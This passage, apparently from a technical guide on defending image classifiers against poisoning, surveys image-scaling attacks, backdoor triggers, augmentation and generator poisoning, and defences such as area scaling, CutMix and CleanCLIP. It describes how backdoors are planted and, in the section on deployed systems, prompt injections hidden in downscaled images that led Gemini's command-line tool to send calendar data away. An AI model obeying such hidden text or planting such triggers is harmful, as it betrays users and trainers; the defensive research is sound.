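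Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attacks to this cause and derived a limit on the share of pixels that a scaler reads. For a square image it is

share ≤ (σ / β)²

Here β is the factor by which each side shrinks, and σ is the width in pixels of the window that the scaler averages over. They found σ for each algorithm by reading the source code of OpenCV 4.1, Pillow 6.0 and TensorFlow 1.14, three libraries that were common in machine learning. The table applies their formula to two reductions and caps the results at 100%.

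| Algorithm and library | Window width | Most pixels read, sides 4 times smaller | Most pixels read, sides 10 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, all three | 1 | 6.25% | 1% |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 100% | 16% |
| Bilinear and bicubic, Pillow | grows with β | 100% | 100% |
| Area, all three | equal to β | 100% | 100% |

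The attacker can choose β by submitting a larger image. Bicubic scaling also gives some pixels far more weight than others, so a figure of 100% does not mean that every pixel counts equally.

Suppose the photographs in the running example arrive at 256 × 256 pixels and the trainer shrinks them to 32 × 32. The 3 × 3 white square in the small image corresponds to a 24 × 24 region, or 576 pixels, in the large one. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker has to whiten only 9 of those pixels, spaced eight apart, in an image of 65,536. Basic bilinear scaling raises the number to at most 36. Area scaling averages 64 pixels to produce each pixel in the small image, so the result is pure white only if all 64 are white. The attacker would have to whiten all 576 pixels, and anyone who opened the file would see a white square.

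Quiring and colleagues found that TensorFlow, PyTorch and Caffe all used bilinear scaling by default. PyTorch used Pillow's wider window, which made its bilinear scaling fairly robust, while the version in another framework was vulnerable. Pillow used on its own defaulted to nearest neighbour. These findings are for versions from 2019, and defaults can change between releases. An algorithm's name is still a poor guide to its safety, because the security company Trail of Bits found in 2025 that libraries implement the same algorithms with different anti-aliasing and alignment.

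### A backdoor that appears after shrinking

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested whether hiding a trigger with a scaling attack weakens the backdoor. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 256 × 256 pixels and used TensorFlow's bilinear scaling to shrink them back to 32 × 32 for the model. The trigger was a black square in the lower left corner. With 5% of the 40,000 training images poisoned, the attack succeeded almost every time, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The success rate was the same whether the square was visible in the full-size images, hidden only at inference, or hidden in both the training images and at inference.

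The scaling attack did not fully hide a solid black square. The square contrasts strongly with its surroundings, so the altered pixels left a patch of odd noise, though Quiring and Rieck thought a quick check would probably miss it. Faint changes spread over the whole picture were much harder to see. In a second experiment, they blended a picture of one class, such as a dog, into pictures of another at 30% opacity. A scaling attack made this otherwise noticeable blend invisible, even on close inspection.

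Hiding the trigger in training files is also useful to an attacker who plans to use a physical object later. Poisoned photographs of a road sign can look clean at full size and reveal the trigger only when resized. The attacker can then put an ordinary sticker on the real sign, without using scaling to hide it.

A simple way to detect a scaling attack is to shrink the image, enlarge the result and compare it with the original. Quiring and Rieck tried two versions of this check. The first compared how many pixels have each brightness, and the second compared where those pixels are in the image. Neither detected the hidden squares reliably, because a small patch barely changes either measure. The first check found 94.5% of the blended images with 1% false alarms, but an adaptive attack that matched the brightness counts before and after shrinking greatly reduced its detection rate.

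Detection has improved since 2020. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) reports methods that reliably find attacks on the whole image, even adaptive ones, and that also perform well when only a small part has changed. Those earlier failures are therefore a reason to avoid the two older checks, but not to give up on comparing the sizes.

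### Robust scaling and pixel reconstruction

Safer scaling algorithms make the attack visible to people. Quiring and colleagues built attack images from ImageNet photographs and asked 36 people what they saw. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow algorithms tested, participants missed most of the hidden pictures once the image was more than five times the target size on each side. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they noticed the hidden picture every time, because the attacker had to change so many pixels.

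The team then designed adaptive attacks. Against Pillow, they restricted most pixels to small changes to keep the attack hidden. Out of 120 image pairs, the attack worked on none with bilinear scaling and on one with bicubic scaling, where it left obvious traces. Against area scaling, their attacks always produced the small target picture, but only by overwriting much of the large one. Most images needed changes to about half their pixels, and the target was visible in all of them. Choosing a large picture that already resembled the target did not solve this problem.

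Area scaling makes the large and small versions of an image show the same content, so a reviewer who looks at either one is judging what the model will learn from. It does not remove a visible trigger. A white square of 24 by 24 pixels, for example, shrinks cleanly to 3 by 3. Area scaling therefore protects a dataset only if a person or a filter checks the images.

Some traces of the attack can also remain. If the attacker prepared the running example for nearest-neighbour scaling and the trainer used area scaling, each white pixel would be averaged with 63 others and raise the brightness by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Quiring and colleagues found that such traces did not make an already trained network choose the attacker's class, though they sometimes stopped it from recognising the original picture. They did not train a network on hundreds of images with the same trace. That would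 be a harder test, because networks can learn faint triggers.

Their second defence repairs the image before it is shrunk. It finds the pixels that the scaler will read and replaces each one with the median of its neighbours, excluding any neighbours that the scaler will also read. The nine white pixels in the running example would take on the colours around them. If the full-size picture was a correctly labelled aeroplane, the poisoned example would become a clean picture of an aeroplane with the right label.

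This median filter stopped every standard attack in the team's tests, and the network recovered its original prediction for at least 99.6% of attack images. At least 98.9% of its predictions on untouched images stayed the same. A faster version, which copies a random neighbour instead, recovered between 88.1% and 97.7% of the predictions and did more damage to clean images. To defeat the median filter, an attacker had to change roughly 40% of the pixels around each one that the scaler reads, and even changing 20% left clear traces. The filter took far less time than running the image classifier, although its running time rises steeply for very large images.

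Area scaling is simpler and suits most training sets, though it blurs images somewhat. The median filter is more useful when a model already depends on a vulnerable scaler that the trainer cannot replace without retraining. Both prevent the attack but do not reveal that anyone attempted it, so a trainer who wants to know which supplier sent the altered files still needs a detector.

These results assume an attacker who wants the small image to look like a chosen picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, a later paper on attacks at inference, combined weaknesses in the scaler with weaknesses in the model behind it and found most existing scaling defences ineffective. An attacker who needs only a wrong answer can make a smaller change than one who needs a convincing picture. Planting a backdoor is a different task, so the finding casts more doubt on using these defences at inference than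 on using them to protect training data.

### Deployed systems since 2025

When the defences came out, Rieck said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had reported a real attack. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) described working demonstrations on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI agent service Genspark. In each case, shrinking an image revealed text that the user had not seen at full size. In the command-line tool, the text made the model send the user's calendar data to an outside email address. This was possible because a connected service was set to approve every action without asking.

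These were demonstrations by researchers using prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions it finds in its input. No one had poisoned the training data, but an attacker could use the same route to deliver a backdoor's trigger to a deployed model, as Quiring and Rieck had done in the laboratory. Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, also report high success rates against Gemini 2.5 Flash with three scaling algorithms, but they used only 20 images, and the overall rate in their summary (84.5%) does not match the 87% to 91% in their results.

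Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of scaling algorithm. It recommends limiting the size of uploads so that images do not need to be shrunk or, if they must be, showing users the image that the model receives. A newer attack supports this advice, which is stricter than the recommendation from Quiring and colleagues to use area scaling.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, used an image generator to blend text into textured scenes such as foliage or woven cloth. They counted an attack as successful if a model failed to report the text at 512 × 512 pixels but reported it at 64 × 64. The success rate averaged 58.75% across four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a separate test on a small open model, area scaling reduced the rate only from 68% to 67%, and a median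 filter, blurring and JPEG compression did no better.

The older attack relies on scattered pixels that averaging dilutes, whereas the letters in Zhao and colleagues' images appear to be broad patterns of light and dark, which averaging preserves. Fine texture distracts from the letters at full size but disappears in the small copy, so a better scaler cannot help. The effect depends on extreme shrinking, and the average success rate fell to 17.68% at 128 × 128 pixels and 6.85% at 224 × 224, a common input size for image classifiers. A model that takes 32 × 32 images, like the one in the running example, is well inside the risky range, though Zhao and colleagues tested hidden instructions, not poisoned training images.

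Their own defence compares the full-size image with nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three algorithms, and rejects it if text appears consistently in the small versions but not in the large one. This cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% after the attacker had adapted to it once. The defence rejected none of the 110 clean images in the two tests, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of one or two per cent, which would wrongly reject hundreds of images in a dataset of 50,000.

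### Poison from augmentation tools

Software alters images after review in several steps, including resizing and augmentation. Trainers often use open-source augmentation code without reading it. *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) presents three ways such code can plant a backdoor in a model even when the original dataset is clean. One keeps every label correct but can produce odd-looking images. Another makes no visibly malicious change. Augmentation normally involves random choices, so code that only appears to choose at random could steer training while every altered image looks ordinary.

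Filtering the stored dataset cannot catch this, because the altered images usually exist only in memory during training. Limits on each supplier's contribution don't help either. Code that stamped 1% of the images on every pass would produce 500 poisoned images per pass in the running example, and 50,000 over a hundred passes.

Some trainers enlarge small datasets with images from a generative model, which gives attackers another way to poison the training data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a poisoned version of this process. The image generator Stable Diffusion made four variants of each original photograph. For some variants in the target class, the attack altered the generator's internal representation partway through, and the remaining steps turned the altered representation into a natural-looking picture.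 Poisoned images made up 20% of the target class, which is about 2% of all training images in a dataset with ten classes of equal size.

| Dataset | ASR |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, reduced to 100 images per class | 98.3% |
| CelebA (faces), reduced in the same way | 97.6% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, reduced in the same way | 72.4% |
| Pets | 69.1% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 53.2% |
| Cars | 39.9% |

The backdoored model's accuracy on clean images stayed within 1.5 percentage points of a clean model's. Twenty people who had been told what triggers tend to look like tried to pick the poisoned image out of groups of five. They were wrong 80.2% of the time, about what guessing would give. A defence that uses another generative model to clean the training images lowered the attack success rate by only 16 to 21 percentage points on the three datasets where the team tried it. Inspecting and cleaning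 images therefore gives weak protection against a poisoned generator.

The attack has limits. The team designed the trigger using a network with the same architecture as the victim's. When the architectures differed, the success rate varied between 50% and 98%. The attacker must also run each input through the generator to add the trigger, which is feasible for an uploaded file but not for a sticker on a road sign. A trainer can avoid much of the risk by generating the extra images in-house, using model files and code whose origin they have checked, instead of accepting a ready-made set.

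### A procedure for the trainer

1. Choose area scaling, or another algorithm whose window grows with the reduction, and test the installed version. Make a black image of 1024 × 1024 pixels with one white pixel in the same position in every 4 × 4 block, shrink it to 256 × 256, and repeat for all 16 positions. A safe scaler gives nearly the same dark grey each time, about 16 on the scale of 0 to 255. Black means that the scaler ignores that position, and a much brighter result means that it relies too heavily on it.

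2. Shrink every photograph once, save the small copies, and use those same files for filtering, review and training. For 50,000 colour images of 32 × 32, they take up about 150 megabytes uncompressed. Reviewers should see them enlarged without smoothing, next to the originals, and investigate any pair that does not match. An automatic comparison can choose which pairs to show them first.

3. Fix the exact versions of the scaling library, the augmentation code and any image generator, and check each file's cryptographic hash against the publisher's before every run. A matching hash shows that nobody has swapped the file, but not that the original was harmless, so someone still has to read augmentation code from an unfamiliar source. Where possible, give that code the images without their labels, so that it cannot change a label and has more difficulty singling out a class. Save a random sample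 of its output during training for review, and repeat the scaler test after every upgrade.

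## Augmenting images during training

Trainers usually augment images anew on each pass through the data because this tends to improve accuracy. Augmentation takes little compute and requires no knowledge of the trigger, but *Augmentation Backdoors* showed that the code has to be trustworthy. An augmentation can weaken a backdoor only if it disturbs the trigger and the attacker's label differently, so that the trigger no longer predicts the label.

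### Flips and crops

Trainers usually flip a random half of the images, mirroring them from left to right. A crop keeps a random part of an image. For CIFAR-10, trainers commonly add a black border four pixels wide to each image, then cut out a window of 32 by 32 pixels at a random position.

In the running example, the window can start at nine positions in each direction. Five keep the full width of the white square and two lose it entirely. The whole square therefore survives in 25 of 81 crops (31%), part of it in another 30%, and none in 40%. Over 80 passes through the data, the model still trains on about 12,300 pictures that contain the whole square and are labelled "aeroplane". Flips and shifts also move the square around, so the model may learn to react to it in places where the attacker never put it.

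*Sleeper Agent* trained its victim models with these same flips and crops, and the attack success rate was still 85.27%, so a trainer who already uses them can't rely on them as a defence.

### Mixup, CutMix and MaxUp

Mixup blends two training images and their labels:

x = a × x1 + (1 − a) × x2

y = a × y1 + (1 − a) × y2

Here x1 and x2 are the images, y1 and y2 are their labels written as class probabilities, and a is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose mixup combines a stamped frog, falsely labelled "aeroplane", with a correctly labelled ship at a = 0.6. If the ship image is mid-grey (128) in that corner, the white pixels become 0.6 × 255 + 0.4 × 128, or about 204. The square keeps 60% of its strength, and the label becomes 60% aeroplane and 40% ship.

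When mixup blends a poisoned image with a clean one, it weakens the trigger and the false label by the same proportion. A model can still learn that a stronger trigger makes the false label more probable, and the attacker will present the trigger at full strength. Mixup is better suited to removing small pockets where the model has memorised an exception for a few images, because it makes the model's output change gradually from one training example to the next.

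CutMix copies a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label according to area. If part of the ship replaces 40% of the stamped frog, the rectangle measures about 20 by 20 pixels. With a random centre, it covers the whole white square about 10% of the time and misses it completely about 83% of the time. The label is roughly 60% aeroplane in both cases, because it depends only on area. When the rectangle comes from the stamped frog instead, a complete square can appear in a picture whose label is mostly "ship". CutMix disturbs the link between trigger and label more than mixup does, though the rectangle rarely covers a small trigger in a corner.

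MaxUp makes several altered copies of each image and trains only on the copy with the highest loss. One version makes the copies with cutout, which blacks out a random rectangle. Once a model has begun to rely on the white square as a trigger, its loss is low on copies that show the square and high on copies that hide it, so MaxUp tends to pick a copy without the trigger. In the running example, that copy is a frog labelled "aeroplane", and training on it might reduce accuracy on clean images.

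### Tests against a visible patch

In *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-18, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. They put a 4 by 4 patch on either all 5,000 images of the target class or 500 of them (the count and rate in the running example), and left the labels unchanged. They tested patched images from one other class. *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the work, averaged 20 runs instead of four. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by clean accuracy.

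| Training | 500 poisoned, 2020 | 500 poisoned, 2021 | 5,000 poisoned, 2020 | 5,000 poisoned, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57% / 94% | 45.6% / 94.3% | 100% / 85% | 98.3% / 85.0% |
| Mixup | 42% / 95% | 23.9% / 94.4% | 100% / 85% | 99.8% / 85.3% |
| CutMix | 23% / 95% | 7.0% / 95.1% | 36% / 94% | 14.1% / 94.2% |

Mixup failed completely when every image in the aeroplane class had the patch. It blends the patch in the same proportion as the label "aeroplane", so the patch still predicts the label perfectly. CutMix produces pieces of aeroplane without the patch, so the network has to learn what an aeroplane looks like. The 2021 figures deserve more weight because they come from more runs, but CutMix did better in both sets.

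The claim in the 2020 title, that accuracy does not suffer, holds for CutMix in this test. Poisoning the whole class had lowered accuracy to 85% because the network learned the patch instead of the class. CutMix raised it by nine percentage points, to about its usual level, so the gain mostly reversed the damage from poisoning. With 500 poisoned images, the gain was about one point.

The 2021 paper also tested augmentation against two of the stealthier attacks described earlier. CutMix reduced the success rate of the hidden-trigger attack from 60% to 10% and that of the clean-label backdoor from 65% to 15%. The corresponding rates were 20% and 25% with mixup, and 65% and 60% with the spectral signature filter. Each rate is based on 20 trials.

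All the poisoned images in these tests had correct labels, but the attacker in the running example changes the labels. CutMix helped by making the network learn what real aeroplanes look like without the patch, which it can't do with a stamped image of a frog. The 7.0% figure may therefore be too optimistic for an attack with false labels, even at the same poison count.

### Poison built to steer the training

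In gradient matching, attackers calculate their poison from the training process, whereas a visible patch is the same however the network is trained. The attackers work out how the network's weights would have to change to produce the error they want. Then they make small changes to correctly labelled images until training on those images pushes the weights in nearly the same direction.

In a 2020 paper, Borgnia and colleagues tested Witches' Brew, an attack that uses no trigger and makes a model misclassify one chosen image. The attacker could alter 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In the adaptive version, the attacker prepared the poison on networks trained with the same defence as the victim's. The table gives the paper's results as the share of about 20 runs in which the attack succeeded.

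| Training | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| Differentially private, little noise | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| Differentially private, more noise | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

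The claim about accuracy does not hold here. The adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time against every augmentation that lowered accuracy by less than one point. MaxUp gave much better protection but lowered accuracy by six points, and mixing four images lowered it by nearly five. CutMix, the best defence against the patch, was the weakest of these augmentations against the ordinary attack. The adaptive attack succeeded less often against CutMix than the ordinary attack did (60% compared with 75%), but this may be chance, since the difference is only three of 20 runs.

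*Sleeper Agent* applies gradient matching to a real backdoor. The attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 training images by the same small amounts, and later shows the model a patch that appeared in none of them. Mixup lowered the ASR from 85.27% to 69.75%, with clean accuracy of 91.32%. The reported margins of error are 5.9 and 10.8 points, so even this modest drop could be partly chance. The attacker had not adapted to mixup, and adaptation helped a great deal in the tests with Witches' Brew. The result contradicts the early optimism about mixup, but *Sleeper Agent* did not test CutMix or MaxUp.

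The poison survives for several reasons. The training images do not contain the patch, so a rectangle has nothing to cover. The labels are correct, so mixing them does not expose a contradiction. The changes span the whole picture, so mixup at a = 0.6 keeps the entire pattern at 60% strength, and any rectangle that CutMix copies contains some of it. The attacker also optimises the changes under random alterations like those in ordinary training, which favours changes that still work after a flip or crop.

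Image transformations can weaken even carefully optimised faint patterns. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, found this for a method that makes small, optimised changes to correctly labelled images. The method is meant to ruin a model's accuracy rather than plant a backdoor, and its designers did not build it to withstand augmentation.

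Using a different architecture from the attacker's disrupted *Sleeper Agent* more than mixup did. When the attacker prepared the poison on one type of network and the victim trained another, the ASR averaged about 30%. It rose to 53.6% when the attacker prepared the poison on several types, none of them the victim's. Keeping the architecture and training settings private therefore has some value, but a trainer who uses a standard network should assume that the attacker can guess which one.

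### What differentially private training costs

Differentially private training limits how much any one example can influence the model. At each step, the software shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, adds the gradients together, and adds random noise to the total. This makes it hard for a few hundred poisoned images to move the weights far, whatever pattern they contain.

Against *Sleeper Agent*, this much noise reduced the ASR to 13.14%, but clean accuracy fell from about 92% to 70%. Less noise preserves accuracy but loses most of the protection, as the Witches' Brew results show. Adversarial training, which trains on images perturbed to cause errors, kept accuracy at 88.63% but reduced the ASR only to 52.83%.

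CutMix is the sensible default for most image classifiers. It has almost no downside and worked well against visible patches, though it offers little assurance against optimised poison. MaxUp's six-point penalty is justified only when the data come from unknown sources and an error would be serious. An attacker can also vary the trigger while preparing the poison so that it withstands the expected alterations, as discussed in the section on transforming images at inference.

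### Adding noise and regenerating images

*DP-InstaHide* averages k images and adds random noise to every pixel, which can hide faint patterns. Each original supplies only 1/k of the average, so the noise is k times stronger relative to it than it would be if the image were used alone. The paper derives a differential privacy guarantee from this. Removing any one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so the number ε limits each example's influence.

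The guarantee is too loose to rely on at practical noise levels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so two images can differ by at most 3,072 in total. Averaging four images reduces this to 768. With noise of scale 16/255, or about 0.063, the formula gives

ε ≈ 768 / 0.063 ≈ 12,000

for a single augmented picture, and a factor of e^12,000 rules nothing out. Borgnia and colleagues acknowledge that such defences usually work better in practice than the theory promises, and their experiments are more encouraging. Adding noise of this scale to MaxUp stopped the adaptive Witches' Brew attack entirely.

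*Active Poisoning* (2024) found no such benefit for brain recordings. With 5% of the data poisoned, adding noise, rescaling the signal, shifting its frequencies or weakening channels generally had no significant effect on backdoors. This may be because the models trained on the original poisoned recordings as well as the altered ones, so the intact triggers stayed in the training set.

Generative purification goes further and redraws each training image. A common version adds enough noise to hide faint patterns, then uses an image generator to remove the noise and fill in plausible detail. This should work best against faint, unnatural patterns. A white square may remain visible through the noise, and the generator is unlikely to remove a trigger that looks like ordinary content. Purification did little against Xiang and colleagues' natural-looking poison, for example. Redrawing can also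 change small details that the model needs, such as the lettering on a road sign.

### Pictures with captions

In an attack on a CLIP-type model, the false label is a caption. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) combined augmentation with caption changes. Their method, RoCLIP, keeps a pool of random captions equal in size to 2% of the dataset. On every third pass through the data, it pairs each picture with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own. If a picture of a dog has a trigger patch and a caption about a lorry, it will then usually get a caption about dogs or an unrelated one. On every pass, RoCLIP also crops, flips, recolours and blurs pictures, and swaps, deletes or replaces words in captions.

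RoCLIP lowered the ASR from 78% to 0% with 150 patched pictures among a million pairs. A smaller experiment, with 90 patched pictures among 100,000, tested the two parts of the method separately. The ASR was 42.3% without a defence, 0.67% with the pool alone, 0.33% with augmentation alone and 0% with both. The last two figures differ by the equivalent of one picture in 300, so augmentation alone was almost as effective against this patch as the full method. Augmentation alone also gave better representations, on which a simple classifier reached 72.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.1% for the full method and 62.1% without a defence. The pool mattered more against poison aimed at a single picture, where it cut the success rate from 12.5% to 0%.

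Zero-shot accuracy measures how often a model classifies pictures correctly by comparing them with captions that name the classes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the full method reduced it from ordinary CLIP's 9.6% to 6.63% on ImageNet, a loss of almost a third, and from 34.9% to 30.14% on CIFAR-10. They nevertheless describe the method's accuracy as similar to ordinary CLIP's.

Augmentation was much less effective in a test by Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*. They pretrained on three million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and added a second training goal that each picture should have a representation close to that of its augmented copy, and likewise for captions. The ASR stayed between 88% and 99% for three of four attacks, but fell to 0.01% for the fourth, a clean-label attack. Their attacker had ten times as many poisoned pictures as the one in the larger RoCLIP experiment.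 Another important difference is that RoCLIP trains on the altered picture in place of the original, whereas this method continued to match the original patched picture with its false caption. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) reports that the method raises the ASR when used in pretraining, which does not agree with Bansal and colleagues' figures.

CleanCLIP itself uses the same two objectives to fine-tune a model that has already learned the backdoor, using clean data. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs and the range of zero-shot accuracy across the four models.

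| Fine-tuning | Patch | Blended | Warping | Clean-label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 18.3–19.3% |
| Matching captions only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 17.8–18.5% |
| Matching augmented copies only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 11.1–13.4% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18.1–19.0% |

Clean data alone hardly weakened the backdoor, so the improvement came from the augmented copies. In the poisoned model, adding the blended trigger to a picture moved its representation by a distance of 1.62, compared with 0.4 in a clean model. CleanCLIP reduced this distance to 0.57, which means the trigger had largely stopped overriding the rest of the picture.

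CleanCLIP needs plenty of suitable clean data. With 50,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 50.3%. With 100,000 pairs from a different dataset, MSCOCO, the ASR was 29.3%. Bansal and colleagues also poisoned a much stronger model, pretrained on 400 million pairs. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs cut that model's ASR from 94.6% to 17%. Its zero-shot accuracy was then 57%, down from 59.6% before the poisoning.

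Tests from 2026 give far worse results. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) tried CleanCLIP against three newer attacks, and the ASR still averaged 71% and 73% on two datasets. With CleanerCLIP, a successor, the averages were 34% and 28%. The paper promotes a rival defence, and it gives the same figure, 19.87%, for CleanerCLIP against one attack on both datasets, which looks like a copying error. *BadCLIP++* (2026) also found CleanCLIP weak. It presents a new attack whose ASR stayed above 96% after every fine-tuning defence tested, including CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP.

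*BadCLIP++* also reports a 64.5% success rate for the old patch attack after fine-tuning, against 10.5% in the original CleanCLIP experiments. The two papers used different models and settings, and the designers of an attack have little incentive to tune a defence well. Even so, the 2023 CleanCLIP result seems to depend on conditions that a trainer cannot count on reproducing. Fine-tuning a downloaded CLIP-type model with augmented copies is worth doing when clean pairs are available, but it does not make a model from an untrusted source safe to deploy.

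## Transforming images before the model sees them

Augmentation works only during training. Someone who receives a finished model, or who doubts that training removed every backdoor, can alter each incoming image before the model processes it. The backdoor remains in the model, but the alteration is meant to stop it from activating. The alteration has to disrupt the trigger while leaving the rest of the image recognisable.

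### How closely the trigger has to match

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, measured how far a trigger can differ from its training version and still work. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel black and grey patch in the bottom right corner of the poisoned images. Moving the patch by two or three pixels at inference cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to below 50%. Darkening the grey pixels also weakened the attack sharply, but brightening them, even to pure white, did not.

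These results probably make backdoors look more fragile than they usually are. Li and colleagues randomly cropped the training images before stamping on the patch, so it was in the same place in every poisoned image. A trainer who works from poisoned files flips and crops images that already contain the patch, which moves it, so the model also trains on it in other places.

### Flipping, shrinking and padding

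Flipping an image takes almost no computing. In the running example, it moves the white square 29 pixels, from the bottom right corner to the bottom left.

Shrinking and padding reduces the image by a few pixels and places it at random on a black background of the original size. (With so small a reduction, the choice of scaling algorithm matters little.) A picture of 32 by 32 pixels shrunk to 28 by 28 can go in five positions across and five down, which makes 25 placements. The white square returns to its corner in only one of them, or 4% of the time, and even then it is slightly smaller:

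3 × 28/32 ≈ 2.6 pixels on each side

In 21 of the 25 placements, the square is at least two pixels from its usual place in one direction or both.

The measured rates fit this arithmetic fairly well. After shrinking by four pixels, the ASR was 1.5% or 1.6%, depending on the network, so the smaller square seems to fail quite often even in its own corner. Shrinking by two pixels allows nine placements. The patch is in its exact place in one of them (11%) and at most one pixel away in four (44%). The ASR was 14.9% on one network and 22.7% on the other.

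The table gives more of Li and colleagues' results, all for ResNet-34. Each cell shows the ASR, then clean accuracy. The faint patch has 20% opacity, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Transformation | Patch | Faint patch | Clean-label | Set-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% / 94.1% | 100% / 93.1% | 98.7% / 93.1% | – |
| Flip | 0.8% / 93.6% | 0.8% / 92.8% | 98.8% / 92.3% | almost none |
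| Shrink by 4 pixels and pad | 1.5% / 91.4% | 1.8% / 90.6% | 4.8% / 89.9% | almost none |
| Random noise | 100% / 79.8% | 100% / 81.4% | 99.1% / 81.9% | – |
| Autoencoder | 2.7% / 87.5% | 1.9% / 87.2% | 2.1% / 88.4% | about 2,000 seconds |

Flipping had no effect on the clean-label attack because its trigger looked the same when mirrored. Noise didn't stop any of the attacks. Doubling its strength from the level shown in the table reduced the plain-patch model's accuracy to 36.4% but left the ASR at 100%. Changes to hue, contrast, brightness and saturation also left the ASR above 92%. Li and colleagues therefore recommend transformations that move the trigger over those that only recolour it.

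Flipping can also change what a picture means. In *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), flipping reduced a traffic-sign classifier's clean accuracy from 96% to 53.5%. Some signs differ mainly in the direction of an arrow, and a mirrored sign may not resemble anything in the training data. The same problem would arise with printed text or with medical images in which left and right matter.

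### Triggers trained to survive movement

An attacker who expects these transformations can apply them to the poisoned images before training. Li and colleagues randomly flipped the poisoned images and randomly shrank them by up to four pixels. They transformed the clean training images in the same way so that the black border from padding would not accidentally become a trigger. The plain patch then had an attack success rate of 100% under both flipping and shrinking by four pixels. The clean-label attack, which shrinking had cut to 3.7% and 4.8% on the two networks, now reached 90.9% and 98.7%.

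Varying the trigger in this way can weaken the attack. On one of the networks, the ASR of the clean-label attack without any defence fell from 95.6% to 86.0%, which Li and colleagues attribute to having too few poisoned images to teach such a varied trigger. Carlini and Terzis also found that attacks using a randomly placed patch work better with more poisoned images, so limiting how much each source contributes helps here too.

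A defender can also shrink images further than the attacker planned for. The attack success rate dropped steeply when the reduction exceeded the four pixels used in training. But every extra pixel of shrinking removes detail the model needs, and the attacker can plan for a larger range.

Ordinary augmentation may unintentionally make a backdoor more robust to transformations. If the trainer flips and crops poisoned images, the model is trained on moved triggers, much as it was in Li and colleagues' strengthened attack. Flipping at inference is then a poor defence, because it moves the trigger to a place where the model may already react to it. A transformation that the trainer never used on the suspect data should disrupt the trigger more, but it will also make the model worse at recognising clean images.

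Physical triggers raise the same difficulty, because a sticker on a real object varies in size, angle and position from one photograph to the next. Li and colleagues printed test images containing the trigger and photographed them from different distances. None of the photographs they published activated the ordinary backdoor, while all of them activated the backdoor trained with random changes. However, they published only a handful of photographs and gave no success rate. Abbasi and colleagues report that sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts can all be effective triggers, although placement, viewpoint and image quality affect how well they work. A physical trigger that works at several distances has already withstood changes much like shrinking and padding, so moving it by a few pixels will probably not stop it.

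### Blur and compression

Blurring averages nearby pixels, which weakens fine patterns much more than broad ones. If each pixel is averaged with its neighbours to the left and right, a regular wave that repeats every p pixels keeps this fraction of its strength:

(1 + 2 × cos(360°/p)) / 3

For a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel, p is 2 and the result is −1/3, so a third of the pattern remains, with light and dark swapped. For a single gentle wave across a 32-pixel image, the result is 0.987, so almost all of the pattern remains. JPEG compression also tends to preserve broad areas of light and dark better than fine detail, which it stores less precisely. A low-frequency pattern, made only of broad, smooth variations, should therefore lose very little to blurring or compression. A blur strong enough to remove it would also remove the shapes in the picture.

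A median filter with a 5 by 5 window would erase a white square of 3 by 3 pixels from the middle of a darker picture, because the square never fills more than 9 of the window's 25 pixels. Many filters extend the image by repeating its edge pixels, so if the square were in a corner, six of its nine pixels would stay white. A trainer can avoid this by extending the image with a neutral colour before filtering.

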